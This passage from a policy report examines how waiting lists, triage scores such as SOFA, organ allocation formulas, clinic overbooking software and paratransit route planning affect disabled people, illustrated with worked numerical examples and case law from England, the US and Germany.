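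Calderdale and Huddersfield's result is weaker evidence. NHS England's *How one Yorkshire Trust eliminated the elective care backlog* reports that all 77 patients have had their care, but so have most people on any list from 2021. It gives figures in weeks only for other groups, so nobody can tell how much the priority shortened the 77 patients' waits. In March 2021, for example, ethnic minority patients with P2 codes waited 7.2 weeks longer than white patients, and they now wait slightly less.

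The trust's rule is still a good model for others. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Trust to move people with learning disabilities up waiting lists*, the board placed people with learning disabilities after cancer and urgent patients, so their priority could not delay anyone in immediate danger. The board gave them priority because they die younger on average, and waiting for treatment can shorten their lives further. The trust also added capacity by working with a private dental service to restart theatre sessions, so patients treated in those sessions did not take anyone else's place.

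Mid Yorkshire set an eight-week deadline for surgery for patients with a learning disability. Mid Yorks' *Blogmas* explains that these patients were waiting longer because their operations were classed as routine, which is the weakness of surgical codes based mainly on the operation. Mid Yorks' *Learning Disabilities 8 Week Surgical Pathway Shortlisted for National Award* adds that some patients can't press for earlier surgery themselves. A deadline protects patients who can't ring the hospital, as others can, to say that they are getting worse.

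The trust wants to extend the scheme to the whole journey from referral to surgery, with a target of 22 weeks: eight for the first appointment, six for tests and eight for the operation. This would be an improvement only while ordinary waits are long. The national standard is to treat 92% of patients within 18 weeks, and NHS England's *Reforming elective care for patients* set out in January 2025 how hospitals should return to it. If they succeed, a 22-week target for patients with learning disabilities would be longer than the standard for everybody else.

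There is little other research. A project team on the improvement network Q reviewed the literature on waiting times for people with intellectual disabilities and found very little. Hurndall and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, of which two, the Barts and Calderdale cases, concern learning disability. The reviewers think local schemes for particular groups look promising, but they can't tell how much of each change the scheme caused, because most schemes combine several measures. NHS England's *NHS publishes waiting list breakdowns to tackle health inequalities* (2025) announced national figures by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, but did not mention disability.

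### What reordering does to total health

Two recent studies estimate the effect of shortening some people's waits more than others'. One gives priority by deprivation and the other by need, so neither shows the effect of giving priority to disabled people.

*Prioritizing Patients from the Most Deprived Areas on Elective Waiting Lists* (Gibbs, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) models eight common operations in England, including cataract surgery and hip and knee replacements. The model follows typical patients week by week from the day they join the list. It allows for the chance that they die, pay for private care or need emergency treatment before their operation, and adds up their remaining QALYs. The paper compares two hypothetical policies. One cuts every patient's wait by four weeks. The other cuts it by six weeks for the fifth of people living in the most deprived areas and by about 3.6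 weeks for everyone else, so the total reduction is the same.

The universal cut produced 12,044 QALYs and the targeted one 11,752, so targeting for fairness reduced the total by 2.4%. People in deprived areas gained less from each week saved because they tend to be in worse health and die younger.

Both policies slightly widened the gap in health between rich and poor areas, but the targeted one widened it by about half as much. The gap grew mainly because people in better-off areas have more of these operations. The least deprived fifth made up 27% of patients joining the list for a hip replacement, and the most deprived fifth 11%. Priority on the list can't help people who never join it. The model assumes that cutting a week from the wait costs the same for every patient, and it leaves out the wait to see a specialist.

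If researchers built the same model for disabled people, they would probably also find a loss, but part of it would come from the quality weights that Harris objected to. The 2.4% figure can't be applied to disabled people, because they may have more or fewer of these operations than others and may gain different amounts from them.

The second study, *Waiting Time Prioritisation for Public and Private Providers* (Kasteridis, Siciliani and Sivey, 2026), first examined about 114,000 hip replacements in NHS hospitals between April 2015 and March 2021. It measured patients' health with the Oxford hip score, which runs from 0 (worst) to 48 (best). England had no national system for prioritising these patients before the pandemic, but surgeons were already doing so to some extent. After allowing for age, other illnesses and the surgeon, patients in the worst health typically waited 15 to 21 days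 less than those in the best health, when the average wait was three to four months.

Pain explains most of that difference. Before the pandemic, patients with severe pain had their operation about four days sooner, but trouble moving about or doing daily tasks generally made no difference. This works against Joan, whose main claim to go before Peter is that she can no longer get out of bed alone. The surgeons' informal ordering also hardly affected the earlier wait to see a specialist, which made up more than a third of the total.

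Kasteridis and colleagues then simulated a stronger rule on 21,151 patients from 2019–20. They kept the number of operations and the total days of waiting fixed, as the conservation law would:

| Hip score before surgery | Patients | Average gain in health, on a scale where 1 is full health | Change in wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 7,022 | 0.65 to 0.69 | 22 to 24 days shorter |
| 13 to 20, and some at 21 to 24 | 7,704 | 0.30 to 0.53 | None |
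| The rest, up to 48 | 6,425 | 0.16 to 0.30 | 25 to 26 days longer |

This rule gains 183 QALYs a year, or 1.9% of the health that the operations produce in their first year. For the 901 patients with the worst scores, the gain is 901 × 0.69 × 22/365, or about 37 QALYs. Doubling the changes in waiting time roughly doubles the total gain. The total hardly changes if longer waits put some people off surgery or slightly worsen its results.

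So giving priority to the worst-off patients raised total health here, whereas giving priority to the most deprived areas lowered it in Gibbs and colleagues' model. The results differ because patients with the worst hips gain the most from a replacement, so helping the worst off and producing the most health mostly require the same order. A hospital can adopt such a rule without deciding which of the two principles is right.

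Joan is an exception. She starts at 0.3 and would gain 0.2, while patients in the study who started at about 0.25 gained 0.53 on average. She will probably move up the list if the hospital ranks by hip score alone, but she will move down if it predicts each person's gain and counts the stroke. Such exceptions are likely to be more common among disabled people, and they don't show up in the average gain for everyone with the same score.

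The study also covers only patients who filled in a questionnaire before surgery, about 60% to 67% of the total before the pandemic. People who can't read the form or answer without help are probably over-represented among those who didn't. A hospital that ranked patients by the score would need another way to assess these people and a way to guard against exaggerated symptoms. It would also have to collect the score earlier, because patients now fill in the questionnaire shortly before the operation, when their wait is nearly over.

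### Patients who miss appointments

The conservation law assumes that every slot is used. In practice some patients don't come, and clinics respond by overbooking, which means giving two patients the same slot in case one doesn't come. Software can make overbooking more efficient by predicting who will miss an appointment.

Suppose a clinic wants to double-book one ten-minute slot. It could use two patients who each have a 50% chance of missing the appointment, or two who each have a 10% chance. The chance that both patients turn up is 25% for the first pair and 81% for the second. Software designed to avoid delays will therefore double-book the first pair.

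But people who miss appointments often have a reason, such as a broken lift or late transport. Suppose a wheelchair user's van has failed to come for half her visits. When it does come, there is an even chance that another patient booked into the same slot will be there too. One of them then has to wait. If she is the one who waits, needs 20 minutes and has a van home at a fixed time, staff may not be able to examine her. If the clinic logs that visit as missed, the model will rate her as more likely to miss appointments and double-book her again.

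Michele Samorani and co-authors described this effect at the start of the 2020s in the United States, where the models predicted more missed visits among Black patients. The software put those patients into overbooked slots more often, so they waited longer at the clinic. Leaving race out of the model doesn't solve this, because other facts about a patient, such as past missed visits, carry much of the same information. Changing the software's goal worked better. When it minimised the wait of whichever group would wait longest, the gap in waiting times closed with little loss of efficiency for the clinic. The same change could protect disabled patients, but the clinic would have to know which patients are disabled.

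Services can treat a record of missed visits in opposite ways. In Barnsley, it gives a patient up to three points and an earlier operation, while in an overbooked clinic it leads to a worse slot. A third option is to help the patient attend.

For three months, University Hospitals of Leicester contacted respiratory patients from the most deprived areas before their appointments to remind them and offer support. Patel and Abeyratne report that the share of appointments missed fell from between 30% and 50% to about 8%, and that these patients became as likely as others to attend outpatient clinics. The trust then extended the calls to all specialties, and by March 2023 about 10% of the patients it contacted missed their appointment, compared with 16% of those it didn't contact.

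The first comparison is a before-and-after figure from one specialty. The second is flawed because people who answer the phone may be more likely to attend anyway. The drop is also much smaller in the wider scheme, which is common when a pilot expands beyond the patients with the most to gain. Leicester chose people by postcode, so a disabled person in a better-off area didn't get a call.

Suppose each call takes five minutes and each appointment ten. Calling 100 patients takes 500 minutes. If missed visits fall from 30% to 8%, the calls save 22 appointments, or 220 minutes of clinic time. If they fall from 16% to 10%, the calls save 60 minutes. Leicester used volunteers, which makes the calls easier to justify, but Abeyratne lists funding and scale among the difficulties. So it makes sense to ring the people most likely to miss their appointment, and the prediction model that would have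 picked them for double-booking can identify them.

Helping patients attend also adds capacity, which reordering them cannot do, because fewer slots are wasted. The wheelchair user gets her appointment and the people behind her wait less. Overbooking fills the slots too, but it makes the people who found it hardest to come wait longest when they do. A clinic that rings her beforehand can ask what went wrong last time, and if the van was the problem, it can book a different one or move her appointment to an hour when the van is usually on time.

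## Worked case: intensive care beds and donor organs

Unlike a patient waiting for a hip replacement, a patient who needs an intensive care bed or a new lung may die before one is available. Doctors can estimate who is most likely to survive with treatment, and giving those patients priority usually saves more lives. But the patients who need treatment most urgently often have the poorest chances of survival, and disabled people can be denied treatment if the estimate wrongly counts a disability as a sign of approaching death.

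### How SOFA can count a disability as organ failure

Many US plans for shortages rank patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). Staff take the worst reading for each of six organ systems over 24 hours, give each one 0 to 4 points, and add the points for a total of 0 to 24. Patients with lower totals usually go first.

| Organ system | What staff measure | 0 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
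| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in | 400 or more | Under 100, on breathing support |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | Under 6 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, and drugs to raise it | Normal without drugs | High doses |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | Under 1.2 | 5 or more, or almost no urine |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Under 1.2 | 12 or more |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | 150 or more | Under 20 |

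These are the thresholds of the 1996 original, which the pandemic plans used or adapted. Experts published a revised score in 2025.

The Glasgow Coma Scale gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. Someone who has never been able to speak gets 1 for speech, so they can score at most 11. That adds 2 points for brain failure to their SOFA score, even if they are fully alert.

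Suppose Iris and Owen have equally bad pneumonia and want the same intensive care bed. Both have an oxygen reading of 180 and need a low dose of a drug to keep their blood pressure up. Iris can't speak and has used a ventilator for years.

| | Owen | Iris today | Iris on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Circulation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Brain | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 3 |

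Iris gets a third lung point because she is always on breathing support, which SOFA requires for a lung score of 3 or 4. A common version of the ventilator score, reproduced by Pathak and colleagues, puts Owen in the best band because his SOFA total is under 6, and Iris in the next band because hers is 8. But both totals have risen by five points since Owen and Iris fell ill.

A hospital could therefore rank patients by how far the score has risen from its usual level. This requires a record of the patient's ordinary readings or someone who knows the patient. It can also understate the risk, because some lasting conditions make an acute illness more dangerous. Weak breathing muscles may slow Iris's recovery from pneumonia, but her inability to speak won't. A doctor has to judge which conditions matter for each patient, because subtracting the usual score would ignore them all.

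### How well SOFA predicts death

The SOFA score's designers meant it to describe how organ failure develops, and it has a poor record as a way to choose between patients. Robert Raschke and co-authors tested it on COVID-19 patients on ventilators. When they compared a patient who died with one who survived, the one who died had the higher SOFA score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Age was a better predictor, since the patient who died was the older of the two about 66% of the time.

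In *Access to Scarce Interventions*, Persad and Roberts cite this result and two others that support the same conclusion. In a simulation, giving ventilators to the youngest first saved more lives than using SOFA or a random draw, and reduced disparities. Data from Minnesota suggested that a SOFA-only score was biased against younger people.

All three studies concern COVID-19, a disease whose death rate rises steeply with age. SOFA does better among intensive care patients in general, so the studies are weak evidence about a shortage caused by a bus crash or a new strain of flu. But they do undermine the argument that a hospital must accept SOFA's effect on disabled patients for the sake of accuracy, because the score wasn't very accurate in the pandemic that prompted most of these plans.

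### The complaints of 2020

Some US plans did not need a score to exclude disabled people. Alabama's allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia. Culotta (2022), in *Understanding the Distributive Equity Framework for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources*, describes how the civil rights office of the federal health department resolved complaints against several states that year:

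| State | Resolved | What the state dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | April 2020 | Exclusions for particular disabilities, and age cut-offs |
| Pennsylvania | April 2020 | Automatic lower priority for people with particular disabilities |
| Tennessee | June 2020 | Exclusions for conditions including advanced neuromuscular disease, brain injury and dementia |

Tennessee's new plan also told staff to adjust a patient's SOFA score when an existing disability would distort it. The Alabama case closed without a finding that the state had broken the law, and Persad and Roberts note that no court ordered any of the changes. The complaints therefore changed the written rules quickly but set no legal precedent.

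In December 2020 the National Academy of Medicine and nine other organisations issued a joint statement, which the health department endorsed. It told hospitals to assess each patient's risk of dying before discharge or very soon after it. Hospitals were not to consider quality of life or long-term life expectancy, or to give a patient lower priority because a disability might mean they needed more resources.

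Following that last instruction can lead to more deaths. Suppose a disabled patient with a 70% chance of survival needs a bed for 20 days, and two other patients with a 60% chance each need it for ten. Treating the two saves 1.2 lives on average instead of 0.7. Persad and Roberts point out that the comparison may also favour a disabled patient, since someone who needs regular dialysis may need far less care than a previously healthy person with severe COVID-19. They also distinguish predictions of how long someone will need a bed, which are uncertain, from the fact that a patient hasn't improved after a week.

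### Surviving this illness or living longest

A rule that aims to save the most lives gives the bed to whoever is most likely to leave hospital alive. A rule that aims to save the most years multiplies that chance by how long the person could then expect to live. These three patients, with invented figures, want one bed:

| | Rosa, 74 | Carl, 45, who has Down's syndrome | Ellen, 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
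| Chance of leaving hospital alive | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| Years of life expected afterwards | 12 | 15 | 38 |
| Expected years gained | 8.4 | 9.8 | 20.9 |
| Years expected at that age in the longest-lived population | 16 | 43 | 43 |
| Expected gain on that standard | 11.2 | 28.0 | 23.7 |

Rosa ranks first on survival to discharge, and Ellen ranks first by a wide margin on remaining life-years. Carl, who has Down's syndrome, is more likely to survive than Ellen, but he ranks below her on life-years solely because people with the condition die younger on average.

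The last two rows use a standard that Persad and Roberts suggest, which measures everyone's loss against the highest life expectancy in the world. An early death therefore counts heavily, a life-shortening condition doesn't count against the patient, and Carl goes first.

This seems the best of the three for someone who thinks dying at 45 is worse than dying at 74. But it relies heavily on age, which US guidance allows only as one factor. Persad and Roberts defend using age partly because people who have had the hardest lives tend to fall ill younger. Someone who thinks Rosa's life matters as much as Carl's will prefer to measure survival to discharge, which also requires the least guesswork. Harris's objection to counting quality of life applies to neither measure, though he would have rejected counting years too.

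Disability groups have sometimes argued that allocation should also ignore a patient's chance of survival, as long as treatment could work. Suppose 20 patients need ten beds, and nobody survives without one. Ten of the patients have an 80% chance of survival with a bed, and two of those ten are disabled. The other ten have a 30% chance, and four of them are disabled.

| Rule | Expected survivors | Disabled patients who get a bed | Expected disabled survivors |
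|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance first | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Lottery among all 20 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Best chance first, but the score wrongly puts the two disabled patients with good chances in the lower group | 7.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The lottery gives more disabled people a bed but saves slightly fewer of them, and it saves about 31% fewer lives overall. Persad and Roberts argue more generally that ignoring benefit may help individuals with poor chances while harming disadvantaged people as a group. The bottom row supports the other side, because misjudging two patients removes most of the benefit to disabled people but reduces total survivors by only a tenth. A hospital that monitored total deaths might not notice.

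### Germany's triage law and its annulment

Germany had no triage law at the start of the pandemic. Doctors followed their professional bodies' guidelines, which, according to Reuters, ranked patients by probability of survival, taking account of frailty and existing illness. Nine people with disabilities or existing conditions feared that this would always put them last. They complained to the Federal Constitutional Court in June 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *German Court Orders Protection of People with Disabilities in Triage Decisions* (2022).

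The court ruled in their favour in an order dated 16 December 2021 and published on 28 December. Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, nobody may be disadvantaged because of disability. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) held that this required the legislature to act, but let it choose any means that effectively protected disabled people.

Parliament responded a year later with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) sets out its main rules for shortages that an infectious disease had at least partly caused:

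- Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term probability of survival.
- They could not count disability, age or frailty.
- Two doctors experienced in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- Once a patient had a bed or ventilator, doctors could not take it away to give to someone else.

The last rule, a ban on what Germans call ex-post triage, caused the most dispute. Suppose a unit is full and the next patient has a 90% chance of survival, while a patient already there now has a 10% chance. Under the ban, the new patient waits. The other criteria apply only when several people want the same free bed, so in a full unit arrival order largely determines who gets treated. A contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) had argued in 2024 that the ban made the rest of the law practically irrelevant.

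The *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, from Germany's disability council, defends the ban where treatment still makes medical sense. Without the ban, a disabled person who accepts a bed risks losing it each time someone with better odds arrives. That fear is serious, especially for someone who came to hospital with their own ventilator. But the patient left without a bed is in equal danger and may be disabled too. A narrower rule could protect personal equipment and still let doctors reassess patients whose treatment is clearly failing.

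Fourteen doctors, supported by their union, challenged the law. The court struck it down by six votes to two in a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. It found that the law limited doctors' freedom to practise their occupation, which article 12(1) of the Basic Law protects, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. Health regulation of this kind belongs to the 16 states unless the constitution says otherwise. The court treated the law as dealing with the consequences of a pandemic, not with fighting the disease.

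The ruling did not decide whether short-term survival was the right criterion or whether the ban on ex-post triage was acceptable. It also left the 2021 duty in place. Verfassungsblog criticized the court for telling "the legislature" to act and then, four years later, ruling that the legislature that had acted lacked the power to do so.

Section 5c is void from the beginning. In June 2026 the state health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that Germany needs a law to protect disabled people in triage and give doctors legal certainty. Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the minutes of their meeting, shows that they first commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it themselves. Until they or the federal parliament legislate, German doctors have to rely on professional guidelines and the constitutional ban on discrimination.

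The disability council wants the new law to go further than the old one and stop doctors from comparing patients' chances of survival at all when several have a real chance. In the example with 20 patients, that rule is close to the lottery, which saved 5.5 people instead of 8. The council worries that doctors who compare chances will associate disability with a poor outlook, a danger the 2021 order also recognised. A law could reduce that danger with fewer deaths than the council's rule by telling doctors to ignore small differences. They would then choose by lot between patients with chances of 65% and 70%, but not between patients with chances of 30% and 80%.

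### How the US ranks people waiting for a lung

Donor organs are always scarce, so officials have time to write detailed rules. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US system, has ranked lung patients since March 2023 by a composite allocation score out of 100, which it recalculates for each donor. The score's weights changed on 7 May 2026 after an emergency vote. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains the vote.

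| Factor | Points from 2023 | Points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biological disadvantage: blood type, antibodies and height, with equal maximums | 15 | 14.17 |
| Access: under 18 when listed (18.89 points now), or a past organ donor (4.72) | 25 | 23.61 |
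| Distance from the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

"Access" here means access to a transplant, not accommodations such as ramps or interpreters. The height points are the closest the score comes to correcting for a physical difference. Most adult lungs don't fit in a short person's chest, so short patients match fewer donors. The score gives them points for that shortage, whatever made them short, so they don't need a diagnosis to qualify.

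The main formulas are:

urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) ÷ 24

survival points = 23.61 × *s* ÷ 1,826

height points = 4.72 × (100^*h* − 1) ÷ 99

Here *d* is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, *s* is the number they can expect to live in the five years after one, and *h* is the share of donors whose lungs wouldn't fit. The urgency and height formulas are both steep. A patient who can expect to live 200 of the next 365 days gets 14% of the urgency points, and one who can expect to live 30 gets 76%. A patient whom half of all donors' lungs wouldn't fit gets only 0.4 points for height.

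Suppose Mei is short enough that 80% of donors don't fit her, and has blood type O, which also limits the donors she can match with. She can expect to live 200 days without a transplant and 1,200 in the five years after one. Frank is of average height with blood type A, and 10% of donors don't fit him. He can expect to live 300 days without a transplant and 1,400 in the five years after one. Both are adults, and neither has antibodies that make matching harder. A lung that suits both becomes available 20 nautical miles from Frank's hospital and 800 from Mei's.

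| | Mei, 2023 weights | Frank, 2023 weights | Mei, 2026 weights | Frank, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 3.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Survival after transplant | 16.4 | 19.2 | 15.5 | 18.1 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Height | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Distance | 7.7 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 14.9 |
| Total | 34.5 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Under the new weights, the lung goes to Frank instead of Mei, who would have received it under the old ones. Mei used to lose about two points to Frank because of her distance from the donor. She now loses eight, which is more than she gains for her height and blood type combined. She would still come first under the new weights if her hospital were 300 miles from the donor.

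The score can also mismeasure the health of disabled patients, much as SOFA does. Its urgency and survival estimates both use the distance a patient can walk in six minutes and a rating of how well they function day to day. A wheelchair user who can't walk because of an old spinal injury will probably be rated as closer to death and less likely to do well after surgery. The first error raises the patient's priority and the second lowers it, but they may not cancel out.

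### Why OPTN changed the weights

Before 2023, boundaries based on distance gave priority to hospitals near the donor. The new score removed those boundaries. MDedge reports simulations predicting that scores of this kind would cut waiting-list deaths by 36% to 47%, with the largest reductions when distance counted for less and survival after transplant counted for more. Transplant doctors who commented on the policy in 2026 say that waits and deaths did fall, but they were defending the score, and their account is not a controlled comparison.

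Early on, transplant rates fell for people with blood type O, and OPTN rescaled the blood type points in September 2023. A second problem grew more slowly, as staff placing organs increasingly offered lungs to patients who weren't next on the list. The federal health agency found that this rise correlated with the new score. OPTN's board reasoned that offers to many distant hospitals were hard to manage, and that shorter journeys would lead staff to follow the list more often.

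This argument has some merit, because points for height and blood type don't help Mei if the lung goes out of sequence to someone else. But the correlation doesn't show that distance caused the skipping, and the change takes points from the factors meant to protect patients like her. Commenters under OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* say that OPTN's lung committee opposed the change unanimously and that early modelling predicted more deaths among high-risk patients. One doctor adds that closer scrutiny had already reduced out-of-sequence offers. If so, enforcing the list would have been the better remedy, since it would not have put Mei at a disadvantage.

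The emergency change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it, so patients and hospitals should check the current weights before relying on the table.

### Livers and kidneys

In December 2018, OPTN's board decided to move every organ to a single points scale of this kind (OPTN, 2019). Lungs moved first, and kidneys and livers were still under older rules when the board changed the lung weights seven years after that decision.

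The US ranks patients waiting for a liver mainly by urgency, with a score that uses blood tests to estimate their risk of dying within three months. One test measures creatinine, which muscles produce. Someone whose muscles have wasted through paralysis makes less of it, so their reading can look normal even when their kidneys are failing. The score can then underestimate how urgently they need a liver, whereas under SOFA a lasting impairment can make a patient look too sick for an intensive care bed.

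Other services could learn from the kidney rules, which count waiting time from the day a patient started regular dialysis, even if a hospital put them on the list years later. A disabled patient whose referral took longer therefore doesn't lose those years.

Britain's National Liver Offering Scheme, which began in 2018, ranks most adults who need a liver by expected benefit. It estimates how long each patient would live over the next five years with and without the liver on offer, and offers the liver to the patient with the largest difference. British transplant doctors later reported that the scheme put younger adults at a disadvantage, and the five-year limit helps to explain why. Suppose a 30-year-old woman would live 4.2 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, while a 60-year-old man would live 2.5 without and 4.0 with. The scheme would favour him because he gains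 1.5 years and she gains 0.4, although the liver might give her another 30 years after those five years.

Counting those later years would help her, but it would penalise people whose disabilities shorten their lives, as it did Carl. With a five-year limit, a patient who can expect 15 more years after surgery scores as well as one who can expect 40. A scheme could keep the limit and give extra points to younger patients, whether or not they are disabled. This would delay older patients, some of whom need surgery more urgently, so the scheme would also need to guarantee a place for anyone close to death.

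### Getting onto the list

These scores can help only patients whom a hospital has put on the list. In 1995 two Californian hospitals refused Sandra Jensen, a woman with Down's syndrome, a heart and lung transplant because of her disability. One reversed its decision after a public campaign, and she had the operation in January 1996. In a survey of US children's transplant centres published in 2009, 43% said they always or usually considered developmental delay when deciding whom to list, and 39% said they rarely or never did.

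Hospitals usually defend refusing a disabled patient a transplant by saying that the patient must take drugs every day for life or the organ will fail. That concern is legitimate for any patient. The fair test is whether this patient will take the drugs with the help available to them. A man who can't manage a pillbox but whose sister gives him his tablets every morning may be more reliable than a patient who lives alone and forgets. If he has nobody to help, the hospital should find out whether a care service could do it before refusing him. The federal section 504 rule now covers transplant decisions, but patients can't challenge a refusal unless they know it was based on disability.

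US hospitals still set their own criteria for accepting transplant patients. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) quotes a kidney specialist saying that people turned down by one hospital sometimes get a transplant through another. He also cites a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly kidney patients get a transplant. Patients can compare centres in a public database and join more than one list. This favours people who can search a database, argue with a surgeon and travel. Many people with intellectual disabilities need help with all three.

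Refusing to put a patient on the waiting list also leaves little record. OPTN plans to track lung transplants and waiting-list deaths by age, height, blood type, diagnosis and region, among other things, but not by disability, and its figures will cover only people already on the list. Hospitals could record every referral, the decision and the reason for it, and offer a second opinion from another centre whenever the reason includes a patient's understanding or behaviour.

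## Worked case: transport for disabled passengers

Unlike a donor lung, a paratransit van can serve several people at once. Each extra rider makes the service cheaper to run but lengthens the trip for somebody already aboard. Route planners therefore decide, many times a day, how much to lengthen one disabled rider's trip in order to serve another. On buses, in taxis and at road crossings, by contrast, the trade-off is usually between disabled people and everyone else.

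### How the software plans a route

Researchers call the planner's task the dial-a-ride problem. The software needs to know:

- where each rider is going, and a time window for the pickup, such as 9.00 to 9.30
- how many seats and wheelchair bays each vehicle has, and when its driver's shift ends
- how long each rider takes to get on and off
- the longest time anyone may spend aboard
- what to minimise, usually driver hours or miles

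A plan is acceptable if each vehicle has room for everyone aboard, each pickup falls within its window, and the times satisfy two conditions:

arrival at the next stop ≥ arrival at this stop + boarding time here + driving time

arrival at a rider's destination − departure from their pickup ≤ limit on time aboard

Checking every plan is impractical. A single van with five riders has 113,400 possible orders of stops, even though each pickup must come before its drop-off, and a van with ten riders has more than two quadrillion. Most software therefore takes one request at a time, tries it in every gap in every van's route, and keeps the cheapest position that breaks no limit. It then swaps riders between vans to see whether the cost falls.

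Disability affects the plan mainly through boarding time. Suppose a rider needs 12 minutes for the ramp and the straps that hold her wheelchair, but the software allows every rider four. The van then reaches the next rider eight minutes late, and probably the one after that too. Entering the right figure fixes the delays but raises the calculated cost of her trip, because eight more minutes of driver time cost as much as a few miles of driving.

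The right figure also has to reach the software. In MTA's *On The Move Online* (2026), New York's paratransit service tells riders that mentioning a new mobility device to the booking clerk doesn't update their permanent record. They also have to call the eligibility unit, and some have to visit an assessment center.

The limit on time aboard protects passengers when the most convenient route would pass their homes without stopping. New York bases the limit on the length of the trip, according to the MTA's *Access-A-Ride Paratransit Service*. A flat limit gives much less protection to people making short trips. E.R. Shipp, a columnist for The Banner in Baltimore, described spending more than an hour and a half on a van to travel about seven miles, while other people got on and off. A flat two-hour limit would have allowed that trip.

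### Fifteen riders and one van

Suppose a van with four seats and one wheelchair bay takes people to a health centre, starting from the centre at 9.00. Twelve of the riders live on an estate five minutes away, and each takes five minutes to get on and off. Four of them want the van to set out for them at 9.00, four at 9.30 and four at 10.00.

Tess lives on the same estate and wants 9.00. She uses a wheelchair and needs 15 minutes to board. Hugh lives in a village 25 minutes away in the opposite direction, boards quickly, and also wants 9.00. His neighbour Lena wants 10.30.

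An estate run with four quick riders takes 30 minutes, or 45 with Tess. A village run takes 55 minutes for one person and 60 for two. The plan that carries the most riders per van hour has three estate runs, one of them with Tess, and a single village run for Hugh and Lena together. Hugh therefore waits 105 minutes to share with Lena.

Tess adds 15 minutes of van time whichever estate run she joins, so comparing riders per van hour doesn't settle which run she should take. If the software breaks the tie by minimising total waiting, it puts her on the last run and she waits an hour, because taking her at 9.00 would make eight other people 15 minutes late. If four more estate riders had asked for 10.30, the same calculation would have moved her to their run.

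| Plan | Van time | Riders per van hour | Tess's delay | Hugh's delay | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most riders per van hour | 165 min | 5.5 | 60 min | 105 min | 105 min | 12 min |
| No delay over 75 minutes | 215 min | 4.2 | 30 min | 75 min | 75 min | 30 min |
| Taxi for Hugh, Tess on the first run | 160 min | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 15 min | 9 min |

In the second plan the operator forbids any delay over 75 minutes. Hugh can no longer wait for Lena, so the van goes to the village twice. It fetches the first estate group at 9.00, the second group and Tess at 9.30, Hugh at 10.15, the third group at 11.10 and Lena at 11.40. Riders per van hour fall by 23%, which is the "price of fairness" on that measure. Tess and Hugh each gain half an hour, and five other people lose about an hour each.

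The third plan avoids that poor trade-off by sending a taxi for Hugh. If the van and its driver cost $90 an hour, the capped plan's extra 50 minutes cost $75, so a $40 taxi is cheaper and quicker. Taxis suit people like Hugh because a taxi's empty seats on a long trip cost the operator nothing. But if he used a wheelchair, the operator would need an accessible taxi and a driver who knew how to secure him.

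A cap requires a much smaller sacrifice in a large network with many vehicles and routes. Ganassoli, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *Justice-informed Planning of Intermodal Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems under Operational Constraints*, modelled commuting in Manhattan by robotaxi, subway, bicycle and foot. One plan minimised average travel time, and the other squared the time by which each trip exceeded a reasonable length and minimised the total. Squaring makes the worst trips count most. Cutting a minute from a trip that is ten minutes too long lowers the total by 19, compared with 3 for a trip that is two minutes too long.

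The second plan reduced this measure of excess by more than 20%, while average travel time rose only from 14.26 to 14.63 minutes. Most of the remaining excess was due to travellers who couldn't afford the faster options. The model gives every simulated commuter the same boarding time, so a paratransit operator with some slow boarders should expect a larger increase in average travel time. Ganassoli and colleagues judge each route by its average time, and suggest a token scheme, much like karma, so that the same person doesn't get the slow trip every day.

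### Software with a measured gain

Better planning can also produce more trips from the same vans. In the 1990s Berlin's Telebus service carried disabled passengers in about 100 minibuses and received between 1,000 and 1,500 requests a day. Ralf Borndörfer and co-authors at a Berlin research institute wrote a scheduler that first grouped requests that could share a vehicle into short segments, then joined the segments into drivers' shifts, choosing the combination with the least driving at each step. Telebus began using it in 1995, and the researchers reported that the service could then meet about 30% more requests a day with the same resources.

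The 30% gain comes from comparing Telebus before and after the change, so other improvements in the same period may have contributed. The figure measures requests served, so it doesn't show whether riders spent longer aboard. Still, the gain is large, far more than most protections for slow boarders would take away.

The reasons Baltimore's shared vans improved are harder to separate. Shipp writes that in summer 2021 the vans had their worst on-time record in more than five years, and that by January and February 2023 about 95% of trips were reportedly on time. In between, the agency hired more drivers and brought in a company that uses vetted private drivers. Its new booking app came out in February 2023, too late to explain the January figure.

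### Baltimore's Call-A-Ride complaints

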